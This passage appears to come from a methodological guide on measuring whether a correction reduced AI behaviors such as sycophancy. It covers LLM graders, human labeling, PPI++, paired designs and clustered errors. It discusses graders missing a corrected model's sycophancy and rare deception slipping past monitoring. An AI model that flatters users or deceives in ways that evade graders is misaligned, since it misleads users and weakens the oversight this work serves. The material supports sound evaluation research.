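In the second step, lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, can reduce noise but can also change the result. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. Similarly, a model that flatters the user in 30% of its replies to some prompt might never do so at a temperature of zero.

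The random order in the third step matters because graders don't always repeat their verdicts. In the study of coding agents, Li had three graders rejudge 100 patches some days later with the same prompt. They repeated 86, 87 and 91 of their verdicts. Li could not tell whether the others changed because the providers had altered the models or because the verdicts are partly random. If a developer grades the baseline one month and the corrected model the next, a change in the grader would look like an effect of the correction.

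Pairing can reduce noise considerably. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

where the correlation is between the two models' results across situations. If each rate has a standard error of 2 points and the results are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 2.0, which is as good as doubling the number of situations.

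### Why a frozen reference set is not enough

Rescoring a fixed set of old, human-labeled outputs can show whether the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) uses such a set to monitor products that a language model grades continuously. When a product's scores fall, either the product has become worse or the grader has changed. The old outputs and their human labels stay the same, so only a change in the grader can alter the gap between its scores and the human ones.

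When the grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When the grader received a stricter prompt, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 runs. *Who Drifted* also tested the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new verdict on the frozen set, which gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

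Rescoring the frozen set can show that the grader is still as accurate on the baseline model's replies as it was before, but not that it is accurate on the corrected model's replies, because the set contains none of them. If the grader catches 90% of the baseline's sycophantic replies but only 60% of the corrected model's, rescoring the frozen set would still give a sensitivity of 0.90.

A frozen set is most useful when a developer must compare new verdicts with old ones, for example because the baseline is no longer available. If the baseline's outputs still exist, regrading them alongside the new outputs is a more direct way to account for a changed grader.

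### Labeling flagged and unflagged outputs

If people use a limited number of labels only on outputs that the grader flagged, they leave out any cases the grader missed. Suppose the grader flags 40 of 1,000 outputs after a correction, and people find that 24 of the 40 show the behavior. Counting only these 24 gives a rate of 2.4%.

This corrects the false flags but leaves out every case the grader missed. To estimate those, people also label a random 200 of the 960 unflagged outputs:

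| | Outputs | Labeled | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 960 | 200 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 26 | 33.6 |

Two positives in 200 is 1%, which implies about 9.6 missed cases among the 960. The estimated rate is therefore 33.6 out of 1,000, or about 3.4%. The developer has to scale up the two groups separately because people labeled all the flagged outputs but only about a fifth of the others. Dividing the 26 positives by the 240 labels would overstate the rate at 10.8%.

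The estimate of missed cases is rough. Two positives in a sample of 200 give a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the number of missed cases could be between about 1 and 34, and the overall rate between 2.5% and 5.8%.

Even if people had found no positives among the 200, the grader could still have missed some. If a share *p* of the unflagged outputs shows the behavior, the probability of finding none in 200 is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 1.5%. So there could still be about 14 missed cases, and the overall rate could be as high as 3.8%.

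Sampling the two groups separately is still efficient when flags predict the behavior well. The estimate of 3.4% has a standard error of about 0.6 points for these 1,000 outputs. Labeling 240 outputs drawn at random from all 1,000 would give a standard error of about 1.0 points, and reaching 0.6 would take about 470 labels.

The baseline also needs human labels for both flagged and unflagged outputs. Suppose the true rate was 3.4% before and after the correction, but the grader flagged every case before it and missed some afterward. If people label only flagged outputs, the rate seems to fall from 3.4% to 2.4%, although the correction has only made the behavior harder for the grader to recognize.

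### Combining labels and verdicts for a difference

PPI++, which adjusts a labeled rate using the grader's verdicts on other outputs, also works for a difference between two models. People label both models' outputs in a random sample of situations, and the estimate is

labeled change + λ × (grader's change in the other situations − grader's change in the labeled situations)

Suppose people label both outputs in 150 of 1,000 situations and find that the rate fell by 8 points. The grader's verdicts show a fall of 6 points in those 150 situations and 9 points in the other 850, so the correction seems to have worked slightly less well in the labeled sample than elsewhere. With a weight λ of 0.5, the estimate is −8 + 0.5 × (−9 + 6) = −9.5 points.

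If the labeled situations are a random sample, the subtraction cancels the grader's errors on average, as it does for a single rate. This is true even when the grader is more lenient toward the corrected model. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight from the data so that the estimate should be at least as precise as one from labels alone. That holds for large samples, but a weight tuned on a few labeled situations can be far from the best value.

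A grader saves fewer labels for a difference than for a single rate. In most situations both models behave alike, so the true difference is zero, but the grader can be wrong about either output and indicate a change that didn't happen. The verdicts therefore contain less information about the difference and two sets of errors. Li derives how much less the grader helps, assuming that its errors are non-differential and that the two models have similar rates:

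gain for a difference = gain for a single rate × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *e*)

The gain is the extra precision from using a grader, expressed as a fraction of the number of labels. A gain of 0.5 means that 100 labeled situations with a grader give the same precision as 150 without one. Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' true results across situations, and *e* is the correlation between the grader's errors on the two models.

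If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, both models have rates near 20%, and there are plenty of graded outputs, then 100 labels measure a single rate as precisely as about 306 labels would without the grader, a gain of 2.06. If *r* is 0.6 and the grader's errors on the two models are unrelated, the gain for a difference is 0.4 × 2.06 = 0.83, so 100 labeled situations are as precise as about 183 would be without the grader. If the grader tends to make the same mistakes on both models' outputs, *e* is above zero and the grader helps more, because shared mistakes cancel in the subtraction.

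Pairing is still worthwhile, because a correlation of 0.6 between the models removes 60% of the variance that the difference would have if people labeled unrelated situations for each model. The grader reduces the variance less partly because pairing has already removed so much of it.

In the example, the limit is 183 even with unlimited verdicts. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) finds a similar limit when people's past comparisons of older models set the scale for scoring a new one. As the number of grader verdicts grows, the variance of any score that depends on this scale approaches a minimum that only more human comparisons can lower.

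### Results on web and coding agents

Li tested this method on agents whose results were already known for every task. In each test, Li drew a random sample of tasks, treated only those as labeled, and calculated a 95% interval for the difference between two agents. Li could then count how often the interval contained the true difference across all tasks.

For the web agents in AgentRewardBench, PPI++ intervals contained the true difference in 89.8% of samples with 20 labeled tasks, 93.3% with 40, 94.1% with 80 and 94.5% with 160. Intervals based on the grader alone contained it in only 76.7% of comparisons. Li suggests 40 labeled tasks as a rough minimum, and recommends using the *t* distribution for small samples, which makes the intervals slightly wider.

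The intervals were therefore reliable, but the grader did little to narrow them. These are the average widths with 80 labeled tasks, in percentage points:

| | Web agents | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| PPI | 17.6 | 19.8 |
| PPI++ | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| Extra labels where the grader's two verdicts differ | 14.6 | 15.0 |

PPI++ made the intervals 13% narrower for web agents and 5% narrower for coding agents. With the best possible weight, 80 labeled tasks would have given the same precision as about 104 for web agents and 87 for coding agents. The original PPI made the intervals wider than they were with no grader. PPI++ hardly helped for the customer-service agents on retail tasks, where its intervals at 40 tasks were 16.7 points wide, compared with 17.3 for labels alone. Intervals from the grader alone missed the true difference in half of those comparisons.

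Concentrating labels on flagged outputs helped a lot in the labeling example, where 60% of flagged outputs showed the behavior, compared with about 1% of the others. The result in the last row of the table is different because the coding graders accepted so many failed patches that their verdicts were a poor guide to where the two agents actually differed. A developer can check which case applies by labeling a small pilot sample first.

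These savings may be larger for a disposition that a grader detects well. A grader with a J of 0.85 would save many more labels than the much weaker coding graders. However, a developer can't know in advance whether the grader will be as good on the corrected model's outputs, so it seems safer to plan for a small saving.

### How many situations to label

The number of labeled situations depends on the size of the change and on how often the two models behave differently. For a standard test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real change, Li's formula is approximately

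number of situations = 7.85 × (*d* − Δ²) × (1 − ρ²) / Δ²

Here Δ is the change in the rate, *d* is the share of situations in which one model shows the behavior and the other doesn't, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's measured differences and the true ones. Without a grader, ρ is zero. The following table gives the approximate number of situations for labels alone:

| True rate | Corrected model fails only where the baseline did | Failures of the two models are unrelated |
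|---|---|---|
| 20% → 10% | 70 | 200 |
| 10% → 5% | 150 | 430 |
| 2% → 1% | 780 | 2,300 |

Each situation requires two labels, so confirming that a correction halved a 2% rate could take up to about 4,600 labels. Halving a 20% rate is much easier to confirm, because the same relative change is ten times as large in percentage points. A grader with the web agents' median ρ of 0.46 would reduce all these numbers by 21%, and one with the coding graders' median of 0.21 would reduce them by about 5%.

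A developer needs fewer labeled samples to measure the difference only on a fixed benchmark. In an example from Li, two versions differ on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by 5 points. Detecting the difference on a benchmark of 300 tasks takes about 217 labeled tasks without a grader, or 202 with one whose ρ is 0.46. Detecting it for future tasks of the same kind takes about 778 without the grader or 613 with it, more than the benchmark contains. Chatbot developers usually care about future conversations, so the larger numbers are more relevant to them.

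Miller similarly recommends that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. In a worked example with continuous scores, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. The example seems to contain an error, since Miller's formula and the stated correlation of 0.5 give a variance of 1/12 instead of 1/9, which would lower the number to about 727. Even so, many tests of dispositions have only 50 to 200 situations, which is too few to reliably detect a change of a few points.

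### Repeated outputs from the same situation

When developers sample several outputs per situation, treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. If there are *k* outputs per situation and the correlation between them is *c*, the variance is larger than for independent outputs by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*

With 100 situations, five outputs each and a correlation of 0.5 between outputs from the same situation, the factor is 3. The 500 outputs then provide about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide as one that treats all 500 as independent.

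*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. Its main experiment used 36 programming tasks with 13 repetitions each. The factor for differences between paired runs ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome, so the 468 pairs provided as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs. Where the factor was 12.4, repeating the tasks added almost no information beyond running each of the 36 once.

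Clustered standard errors correct for this. They add to the usual variance a term for how far outputs in the same group deviate from the average in the same direction. For a difference between two models, Miller's formula is

clustered SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ over groups of [sum of (difference − average difference) within the group]²)

where *n* is the total number of paired differences. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the naive one.

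When every situation has the same number of outputs, the developer can get nearly the same result more simply by averaging each model's outputs within a situation, subtracting one average from the other, and treating the situations as the sample. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, instead resamples whole groups of outputs to calculate an interval. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate effect for each group and can compare more than two models at once. If a language model wrote several variations of each scenario, each group should be a scenario with all its variations.

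Repeated outputs are still useful when they are easy to generate and grade automatically. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Human labels are more useful when they cover new situations, with one randomly chosen output per model in each, because a second label from the same situation usually adds less information than one from a new situation.

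### What to report

James Fiedler, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a checklist for reports based on graders:

1. State whether the results are raw verdicts or corrected estimates, and name the estimator.
2. Treat estimating one model's rate and comparing two models as separate tasks, because they need different calibration.
3. State whether the models share a calibration set, justify this if they do, and give the size of the set.
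4. Give confidence intervals and explain which sources of randomness they include. For comparisons, keep the models' outputs paired when resampling.
5. Report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, also report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
7. Make a weaker claim if J is low or differs a lot between the models, and don't pick an estimator because its result is favorable.

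The fifth item is most informative when the developer reports it separately for each model. Li recommends publishing the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates for every version. These rates also reveal changes in sensitivity and specificity that cancel out in J.

A difference in J can clearly show that the grader performs differently on the two models, but failing to detect one is only weak evidence that it performs the same. Suppose that people label 200 random outputs from each model, both models have a rate of 20%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on both. The 95% interval for the difference in J then extends about 0.14 in each direction, so a 0.10 fall in specificity could easily go unnoticed, although it would add 8 percentage points to the corrected model's measured rate. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary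 but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set between the models. A developer who has labels from both models doesn't need to share a calibration set and can estimate the change directly.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods remove the grader's errors relative to the human labels, but errors in the labels themselves remain in the estimate. In AgentRewardBench, two experts labeled the same 84 web-agent runs and agreed on 89.3% of them, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78. If both experts were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was wrong about 5.7% of the time.

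Mistakes at that rate matter a lot for rare behaviors. In the labeling example, people found two positives among 200 unflagged outputs, which added about 9.6 cases to the estimate. An annotator who wrongly labels 1% of clean outputs as positive would find two on average even if the grader had missed nothing. If a second person rereads only the positives, the corrections can only lower the rate. It is better to have the second person also label a random share of the negatives, without seeing the first verdict, and to settle disagreements by discussion.

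Annotators can also make different errors on the two models' outputs. If the corrected model sounds more careful, it may mislead annotators as well as the grader. Wen and colleagues' disputed study of training on human approval suggested that this can happen. Removing the models' names only partly helps, because annotators may still recognize the corrected model by its style. Asking them to guess which model wrote each output would show how well the blinding worked.

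As a precaution, the sample can include cases where the facts are known, such as ones where the user makes a false claim and the annotator has the correct answer. If people's labels show a fall in sycophancy but the model endorses false claims as often as before, the annotators may be responding to the model's tone. This check covers only sycophancy on questions with a correct answer, so it can't validate the labels for flattery or for encouraging a user's anger.

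For very rare behaviors, a human-labeled sample may be too small even if every label is correct. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged outputs contain an act of deception, people would have to read about 3,000 of them and find none, and comparing two models requires this for each. A developer who can't label that many can test situations designed to provoke the behavior, where it is more common and a change is easier to detect. The result then applies to those situations and doesn't establish how much the behavior changed in ordinary use.
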